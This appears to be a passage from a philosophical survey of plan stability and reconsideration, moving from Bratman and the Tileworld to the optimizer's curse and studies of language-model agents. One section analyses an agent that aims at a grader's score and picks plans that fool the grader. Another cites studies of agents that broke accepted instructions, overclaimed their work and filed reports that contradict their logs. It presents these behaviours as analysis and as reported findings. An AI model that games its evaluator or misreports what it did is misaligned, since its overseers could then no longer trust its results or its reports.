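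The agent deliberates unless its average distance from the other squares, divided by the number of new holes, is greater than its distance from its target. Suppose the target is 3 steps away, the average distance is 8, and two new holes have appeared. Since 8 ÷ 2 = 4 is more than 3, the agent carries on. If four new holes had appeared, 8 ÷ 4 = 2 would be less than 3, and it would deliberate.

The comparison takes little computation, but it doesn't account for how many points the holes are worth or whether the new ones are nearby. Cariani also objects to describing it as reasoning about whether to reason, since the agent is only running a basic test on its surroundings. His more important complaint is that the test depends on particular features of the Tileworld and may not suit an agent with a different goal, even on the same grid.

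A more general rule would reopen a plan whenever an alternative seemed sufficiently better overall. Cariani rejects this because working out how good an option is overall is most of what deliberation does. His own proposal uses the separate factors that make an option desirable, which he calls its determinants, and only those that the agent can assess at almost no cost. An incompatible option reopens the plan if it is much better than the current intention on at least one of them:

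*d*(alternative) − *d*(current intention) > *τ*,

where *d* measures the option on that factor and *τ* is the threshold for it. Each factor has its own threshold.

Suppose an agent is heading for a 12-point hole 10 steps away. Its thresholds are 5 points for value and 6 steps for nearness. A new 20-point hole triggers deliberation because it is worth 8 points more. So does a 10-point hole 2 steps away, because it is 8 steps nearer. A 14-point hole 7 steps away does not, because it is worth only 2 points more and is only 3 steps nearer. Pollack and Ringuette's override is a special case of this rule, with points as the only factor.

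The factors can also reflect the agent's wider aims. Suppose this agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible, has 90, and is 3 steps from an 8-point hole when a 10-point hole appears 4 steps away. The new hole is worth only 2 points more and is slightly further off, so it meets neither threshold. But filling it would be enough to reach 100. If the agent treats "reaches the target" as a separate factor, it will reconsider its plan.

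Cariani compares an alternative only with the agent's current answer to the same question, such as which hole to fill next. Someone who has planned a trip to a Broadway musical might reconsider if a favourite artist announces a concert at home that weekend, because the musical and the concert are both answers to the question of which show to see. If the agent has not yet settled a question, it has no plan to reconsider and can deliberate as usual when the time comes.

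The rule will sometimes reopen a plan needlessly and sometimes fail to reopen one when it should. A hole worth 1 point will reopen the plan if it is right beside the agent. A 16-point hole 5 steps away will not, because it is 4 points better and 5 steps nearer, and neither improvement reaches its threshold. Together, though, the two improvements might make it clearly the better choice. Cariani accepts that the override must be imperfect, since an override that perfectly predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. This justifies some mistakes, but not any particular rate of them. He has not tested the rule in simulations, and asks others to compare it with rival rules. For now, its main advantages over earlier rules are that it applies to many tasks and responds to what has changed instead of to the passage of time.

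### What a designer can build in

A designer who sets an agent's thresholds judges a general rule by its results and does not have to perform the acts that follow from it. Because of Smart's problem, Bratman required a reflective person to reconsider whenever a change of plan would obviously be worth the trouble. A designer can build in the rule with the best long-run results, whether or not it includes an exception for obvious cases. Bratman therefore conjectured that the unrestricted two-tier theory he rejected for people might suit the design of machines. He even allowed that the best rule for some machines might be McClennen's resolute choice.

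Suppose someone enters a robot in the toxin competition. Drinking the toxin would do 1,000 dollars of damage to the robot, and the billionaire will read its program at midnight. If the program includes an exception for obvious cases, he will see that the robot would pour the toxin away, and he will pay nothing. If the program makes the robot follow through, its owner will end up with 999,000 dollars. The owner should choose the program that follows through. Even a defender of the standard view can agree, because choosing it is the owner's best option at the time.

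The conjecture is therefore right about a robot that never assesses its own rules. A robot that does is harder to classify. Bratman calls agents reflective if they seek a justification both for the rules they accept and for the acts they perform. Suppose the robot can do this, and works out in the afternoon that the money is safe and that drinking will only damage it. What happens next depends on how it was built:

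- If it cannot change its behaviour, it will drink while judging that it should not. It resembles Sobel's woman, whose effort of will keeps her from answering the door, and Mintoff would deny that it is carrying out an intention.
- If it can change its behaviour and accepts the standard view, it will pour the toxin away. The billionaire can foresee this, so its owner will get nothing.
- If it can change its behaviour but accepts Gauthier's or McClennen's argument, it will drink without any conflict. But a person who accepted the same argument could do so too.

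Being a machine makes no difference in the last two cases. Whether a reflective robot could rationally follow through depends on whether Gauthier and McClennen are right about reflective agents in general. Bratman needs to contrast designing an agent with being one, and he concluded that a theory of stability should depend on the project it serves. A person can also be her own designer when she trains her habits, but she later has to act on them.

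Most plans do not put designers in this position, because a filter can prevent the conflict. If a Tileworld agent's filter discards a better hole before deliberation begins, the agent, like the children in Holton's imagined world, never judges that it should change course. If it later finds from its records that its threshold has made it miss many good holes, it could lower the threshold to get better results. On a two-tier theory, this is how it should assess the rule.

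### Choosing ends and means together

BDI designs usually separate choosing what to achieve from working out how to achieve it. In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) teach that deliberation produces intentions and means-end reasoning produces plans. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that this division is mistaken. It disputes Bratman's view that forming an intention ends deliberation, comes before planning, and shifts a person's attention from ends to means.

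The argument draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of its actions from their outcomes. In model-based reinforcement learning, it also learns how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. It can then plan by simulating series of actions before taking any of them. The abstract defines planning as this kind of simulation, which makes comparing ends and finding means parts of the same calculation.

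In a two-stage game, going left leads to room A with probability 0.7 and to room B with probability 0.3, while going right reverses these probabilities. If the best prize in room A is worth 10 and the best in room B is worth 4, going left is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and going right is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. If the best prize in room A falls to 2, going left is worth 2.6 and going right is worth 3.4, so a player who uses the model will switch to going right. The abstract cites experiments in which people's first choices respond this way to later rewards and to the chances of reaching them.

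These experiments are good evidence that people consider means when they choose ends. Bratman can accept this, since a traveller deciding whether to go home on Sunday may consider how hard it would be to reach the airport. BDI theories can also combine the choice of means with the choice of ends. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, a paper that dates from 1991, Rao and Georgeff (2013) discuss Phil, a congressman who is sure to keep his seat in the House of Representatives but could stand for the Senate instead. Keeping his seat is worth 200 to him, winning a Senate seat 300, and losing the Senate race 100. If his chance of winning is *p*, standing for the Senate has an expected value of 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*), so he should stand if *p* is above 0.5.

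Phil can also commission an opinion poll before he decides. Rao and Georgeff start with a tree of everything he believes he could do, remove the branches he does not want, such as retiring from politics, and keep only the best remaining branches as his intentions. His best plan might be to commission the poll and stand for the Senate if the result is favourable. He would then have formed an intention by choosing an end and the steps towards it together.

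Once the agent has started to act, a planner that repeats the whole simulation after every step is like Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent, and wastes time in a slowly changing world. If it instead keeps the result and works only on the remaining details, the result does the job of Bratman's plans. According to the abstract, reinforcement learning can group small movements into larger units, such as getting a drink, and use those units in a simulation. An agent that carries out such a unit without reconsidering the choice at every movement is already committed to it for a short time. The challenge therefore counts against choosing ends strictly before means, but not against the stability of plans.

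Shaozhe Cheng and colleagues (*Cognition*, 2023) compared people with planners that maximise expected reward. In a navigation game, participants steered towards one of two equally desirable destinations. When an unexpected drift made the other destination the better choice, people tended to continue towards the original one, whereas the reward-maximising planner switched. People also tended to avoid routes that kept both destinations open, and so committed themselves early.

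This is evidence that people keep to their plans for reasons that this kind of planner leaves out, but it does not show that they are right to do so. If the drift made the other destination only slightly better, reconsidering might have taken more effort than the improvement was worth, as it would have for the man at the theatre. A planner that also took the effort of thinking into account might behave more like the participants. It would then have to store its chosen destination and keep it unless something important changed.

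## Agents that search for a plan, choose it and carry it out

A planner that switches destinations whenever another one looks better depends on how well it judges the alternatives. Many artificial agents make this judgement by searching. In outline, such an agent repeats five steps:

1. It generates several possible plans.
2. It predicts what each plan would lead to and gives it a score.
3. It selects the plan with the highest score.
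4. It carries out one or more steps of that plan.
5. It observes the results, then continues, changes the rest of the plan or searches again.

In a language-model agent, a program trained to produce text does some or all of this work. It writes out its reasoning and acts by calling tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes current agents as reading instructions, calling tools, revising their plans and checking their progress until they judge the task complete.

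The plan with the highest score may still be unreasonable to carry out. The score may be too high, it may measure the wrong thing, or it may depend on later actions that the agent won't take.

### Why the winning plan disappoints

Suppose an agent compares several plans that are all worth 0. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors average zero, and they have a standard deviation of 1. With three plans, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. With 10 plans it will be about 1.5, and with 100 about 2.5. Whichever plan the agent chooses, it gets 0. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

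The curse arises even though no single estimate is biased. The agent is more likely to choose a plan it has overestimated, so on average it overestimates the plans it chooses. Smith and Winkler explain that the estimates are unbiased given the true values, but the agent knows only the estimates when it chooses and must infer the true values from them.

The effect is smaller when some plans really are much better than others. In their *Correction to* the 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give these figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

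| Gap between one option and the next | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper had put the disappointment at a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.

If every plan has the same inflated chance of winning, the curse does not harm the choice among them, but it does harm when the agent compares the winner with an option from outside the search. Suppose the agent could also do something certain to be worth 1. After searching through 100 worthless plans, it will usually prefer one that looks worth 2.5, and so lose 1.

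The curse also affects replanning. Suppose an agent halfway through a plan scores the rest of it again and compares it with ten new plans that are equally good. One of the new plans will score highest ten times out of eleven, so the agent will usually switch and gain nothing. If switching has any drawback, each switch will leave the agent worse off. A designer therefore has a reason to make the agent keep its plan unless an alternative is better by a clear margin. This reason is independent of Bratman's argument for stability, which relied on the time and effort of reconsidering and the benefits of coordination.

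### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent should have expected before it made the estimate. Suppose the true values of plans of this kind have an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of *σ*. If both follow the normal bell curve, the best corrected value for a plan with estimate *V* is

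*m* + [*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *σ*²)] × (*V* − *m*).

The fraction in brackets determines how much of the estimate the agent keeps. It is one half if plans differ from one another as much as the estimates err, so with *m* = 0, a plan that scored 2.5 has a corrected value of 1.25. If the plans do not differ at all, the fraction is zero and the agent ignores the scores.

If the agent starts with the same expectation for every plan and all its estimates are equally reliable, the correction lowers the winning score but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change if some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The label on each of the other nine is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and these labels range from 36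 to 60. The box marked 60 looks best, but the nine labels average about 48.6 and vary about as much as the dice alone would produce. The best guess for the box marked 60 is therefore about 49, so the agent should take the box with exactly 50. The other nine boxes in fact held 45 coins each.

Other readers asked where the prior expectations should come from, and one complained that the correction only replaces one set of estimates with another. This is a limitation, because the correction removes the average disappointment only if the agent is right about how much plans vary and how much its estimates err. In the example with 100 worthless plans, an agent that wrongly assumed *s* = 1 would still value the winning plan at 1.25 and prefer it to the option worth 1.

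Another remedy is to evaluate the leading plan a second time before acting on it. If the second estimate's errors are unrelated to the first's, it is not inflated, because the plan was not chosen for scoring well on it. But a second estimate from the same faulty model will probably contain the same error.

### When the agent aims at the score

The optimizer's curse needs only accidental errors, and the problem is worse if the agent looks for errors. Suppose some engineers want a machine to make diamonds. They build one part that proposes plans and another, the grader, that predicts how many diamonds an expert would expect each plan to produce. They make the first part aim for high grades. If a plan to make convincing fakes would get a higher grade than any plan to make real diamonds, the machine will choose the plan to make fakes.

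Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, take this as an argument against the whole design. They object to giving the machine the goal of high grades, not just to the grade being an imperfect measure of diamonds. A machine that wanted diamonds could also make mistakes, such as buying fakes from a clever swindler, but it would have a reason to avoid being fooled, because it would end up with fewer diamonds. A machine that wants high grades has no reason to avoid a plan that fools the grader, since that plan is a complete success by its own standard. As it gets better at searching, it gets better at finding such plans, so the engineers need a grader with no errors that the machine can find.

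The researchers also deny that planning requires this motive. A person may think of three plans, ask which seems best and choose it, without wanting to find whatever plan would seem best to her. If she suspected that a line of thought would trick her into approving a bad plan, she would avoid it. Unlike the machine, whose goal is a favourable judgement from the grader, she uses her own judgement as a guide to what she wants.

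A high grade is like the million dollars in the toxin puzzle because it comes from having the plan graded, not from the plan's results. A machine that values the grade for its own sake may choose a plan for a reason unrelated to whether carrying it out would serve the engineers' aim.

Critics of the argument reply that the engineers face much the same difficulty if they try to make the machine want diamonds directly. To train it, they have to judge its behaviour, and if they mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, it may end up wanting pictures. A machine whose aim is almost right could then search just as hard for plans that satisfy the part that is wrong. The critics add that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular machine cannot exploit it. Comparing three plans instead of a million is not automatically safer either, because whatever selects the three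 may select them badly.

A defender of the argument can answer that a machine aimed at diamonds needs only the right aim, while a machine aimed at grades also needs a grader it cannot fool. The critics respond that these problems overlap, because engineers who could judge plans well enough to instil the right aim would also have most of what they need to build a good grader.

The argument is a good objection to making the score itself the aim, since that gives the agent a reason to defeat its own safeguard. It is less convincing as evidence that the alternative is easier to build, because even a machine whose aim is to make diamonds needs a test for what counts as one. If a cheaper process leaves impurities in the stones, a search for the cheapest process will favour whatever borderline cases the machine accepts. The Bayesian correction does not solve this problem, because it assumes errors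 of a known size, and an intensive search can find a rare plan with an enormous error.

### Scoring what the agent will actually do

A correct score for a plan can still be misleading if the agent will not carry the plan out as written. Suppose a ten-step plan is worth 100 if completed, a three-step plan for the same task is worth 80, and an unfinished plan is worth nothing. If the agent completes each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, it will finish the longer plan with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the shorter with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. The longer plan is worth about 60 to this agent and the shorter about 69, so it should choose the shorter one. A sophisticated chooser makes the same adjustment when she expects to depart from a plan later.

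Predicting later choices can also raise a plan's value. Suppose a delivery robot can take a direct road in 30 minutes or go to a junction where two other roads begin. One is clear and takes 20 minutes, the other is blocked and takes 60, and the robot can't tell which is which until it arrives. A fixed plan to go to the junction and turn left takes 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes on average, which is worse than the direct road. But at the junction the robot will see which road is clear and take it, so this route takes 20 minutes. An agent that scores fixed sequences of steps will miss this, because it ignores its own ability to respond to what it learns.

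Engineers who control vehicles and chemical plants often use receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first, measures the result, and then plans the same number of steps ahead from there. It chooses every step afresh using the latest measurement, so the question of whether an earlier plan makes the present step reasonable doesn't arise.

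Receding-horizon control works well when the controller's aim stays the same and the main difficulty is imperfect prediction. But the first step may make sense only because of later steps that the controller will not take. Receding-horizon control is then naive choice, and it fails in the same way as the woman who planned to wait for the 10 and then took the 6. Replanning doesn't correct the robot's mistake about the junction either. If the robot scores only fixed sequences, it takes the direct road at the start and never reaches the place where replanning would have helped.

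The length of the window also matters, because a controller that looks five steps ahead will never start a job that has a reward of −3 now and +10 after six steps. The controller commits only to its next step, so other agents cannot safely rely on the later steps in its plan. This removes one of Bratman's main reasons for having plans.

### Models that work out the right step and take another

Language-model agents sometimes fail to carry out a step they have just correctly worked out. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this with Google's Gemma2 models in a game with several buttons. Each button gives a random reward with its own average, and the player has 50 turns to collect as much as possible. A good player has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press the ones that have given high rewards. A standard rule for this, upper confidence bound,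 adds a bonus to each button's average reward so far, larger for buttons tried less often, and the player presses the button with the highest total.

Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this rule, calculate the totals and act on them. Over 64 games, 87 per cent of its calculations identified the right button. Even when the calculation was right, the model pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time (64 per cent according to the paper's introduction) and the button it had calculated was right only 21 per cent of the time.

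The model had no new information between the calculation and the act, so this was not justified replanning. But the failure may be narrower than a general inability to act on conclusions. Throughout the study, the models neglected buttons they had not yet tried. With ten buttons and written reasoning allowed, the two larger models tried only 65 per cent of the buttons on average, and without written reasoning all the models tried about 25 per cent. When Schmied and colleagues made the largest model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard rule, so most of its losses seem to have come from leaving buttons untried.

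Further training reduced the habit. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the two smaller models for reasoning that led to good results. Both models then came closer to perfect play, and the smallest tried more of the buttons. At noughts and crosses, its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game. They conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but their main results measure scores and exploration, not how often a trained model acts on a correct calculation. They tested only small and medium-sized models and call for research on larger ones. Their figures are good evidence that a model can state the right step and take another, but not of how often the strongest agents of 2026 do so.

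### Whether agents follow a plan they have been given

Some systems use one model to write the plan and another to carry it out. This makes it easier to compare the plan with its execution, but the second model can still fail to follow the plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined a similar arrangement, in which people supply the plan. They analysed 21,120 attempts by SWE-agent, a system that uses a language model to fix software faults, across four models, two collections of programming problems and eight variations of the plan.

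Agents with no explicit plan fell back on methods they had learned in training, which were often incomplete and applied inconsistently. The standard plan helped them solve more problems. Reminding them of it periodically reduced violations of the plan and could improve results further. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

Reminding the agents of the plan tended to improve their results, so many of their departures from it were probably drift. If they had mostly left the plan because they had found something better to do, the reminders should have made their results worse. A reminder does for an agent that drifts roughly what Holton thought rehearsing a resolution does for a person. The harm done by poor plans supports the other half of the linking principle, that following a plan faithfully is no achievement if it was a bad plan to adopt.

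### Telling replanning from drift

An agent that stops following its plan may have learned something that justifies a change, or it may simply have lost track. Looking only at whether its actions match the original plan cannot distinguish these. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that goes some way towards doing so. An evaluator receives the user's goal, the agent's declared plan and a record of what the agent did. It has to judge whether the agent completed the parts of the plan, not whether the plan was good or the task succeeded. Three features of the rule matter here:

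- If the agent explicitly revises the plan, the evaluator judges its later actions by the revised version.
- Extra actions and repeated attempts do not count against the agent unless they replace or prevent a planned step.
- A step counts as complete only if the agent's actions or their results show it. Mentioning the step in its reasoning is not enough.

Suppose an agent plans to book a direct flight, finds that it is full, writes a new plan with a connection in Madrid, and books that. Under this rule, it has followed its plan. If it books the same connection without revising the plan, it has departed from the plan, even though the booking is just as sensible. An agent that rewrites its plan for no reason before every step can score perfectly without keeping any plan for more than one step. The rule therefore tests whether a change was explicit, which is easier to check than whether it was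 justified. To judge whether a change was justified, an evaluator would also have to ask what the agent had learned since it made the plan, and whether that made another plan better by enough to justify switching.

The requirement for evidence of action is sensible, because agents' accounts of their own work are not always accurate. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites other studies from the same year in which agents accepted instructions about how to work and then broke them, claimed to have completed more than they had, or wrote reports that differed from the logs of their actions. The paper itself is about promises that an agent has no means of keeping. For example, an assistant might tell a user that it will check the price again tomorrow, when nothing will start it running then. Persistence would not help, because the mistake is adopting the plan in the first place.

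Agents can also keep to a plan for too long. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, studied cases in which a user changes a request during a conversation and the agent still acts on parts that the user has withdrawn. They turned automatically marked tasks into conversations in which the request changes. In a set of 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of outdated information in the conversations increased. Across eight models, agents produced fully correct solutions less often when they had to work out the final request from a changing conversation than when they received it in a single message.

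This is the opposite of drift, but both failures may have the same cause. A language-model agent works from a long record of old and new plans and of abandoned and current requests, and the record may not mark which ones still apply. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that writes down the requirements still in force before it produces an answer. On a separate test, this raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. They call it a partial remedy, and the system still missed most of the possible marks.

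### Storing commitments outside the model

Several proposals from 2026 go further and give the agent a separate record of its commitments, much as the architectures of the 1980s had a store of adopted plans. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) reports a test of one such design, in which the language model suggests what to do and ordinary program code manages the commitments. When the experimenters removed the record and changed nothing else, the agent abandoned its plan at almost every step.

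This is strong evidence that the store kept the plan in place in this system. It is not evidence that keeping the plan was useful or reasonable, because the agent achieved none of its tasks with or without the store. An agent that reliably carries out useless plans would give the same result.

*Proactive AI* (2026) proposes that an assistant that starts conversations keep a record of the messages it intends to send later and the occasions for reconsidering them. For example, it might plan in the morning to ask at six how the user's interview went. If the user mentions at noon that the interview has moved to Thursday, the assistant can change the message or its timing, and it can check again when the message is due. The design draws directly on Bratman, Israel and Pollack and on Cohen and Levesque. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) addresses the related problem of what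 an agent can salvage from its earlier work when the user's request changes, which it treats as a form of belief revision.

Ferreira describes intentions as commitments with conditions for keeping and ending them, but argues that a lasting intention does not settle when to act on it. In his example, a personal assistant notices a critical warning at the user's workplace, several family messages about a school event, and a sign that the user has not moved for hours. The assistant has standing commitments relevant to all three, but it must still decide which to raise now and which can wait. Ferreira presents this as a theory and reports no experiments, so he does not show that any particular way of making this decision works.

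*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how an agent should choose between patching a partly failed plan, making a new one and giving up, a choice that the older commitment strategies mostly left out. The value of patching falls as the damage increases. In one case, a new plan would be worth less than giving up, so the agent should never replan, and should patch the old plan only while patching is worth more than giving up. Suppose the undamaged plan is worth 100, each unit of damage takes 10 off the value of patching it, giving up is worth 30 and a new plan is worth 20. The agent should patch the old plan until the damage reaches 7 units, and then give up.

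The threshold is only as accurate as the values used to calculate it. If the agent found the new plan by searching through 100 candidates, its estimate of 20 is probably too high, but that makes no difference here. If the estimate had been 45, however, the agent would start to replan at 5.5 units of damage, and it might give up a plan still worth 45 for one actually worth much less.
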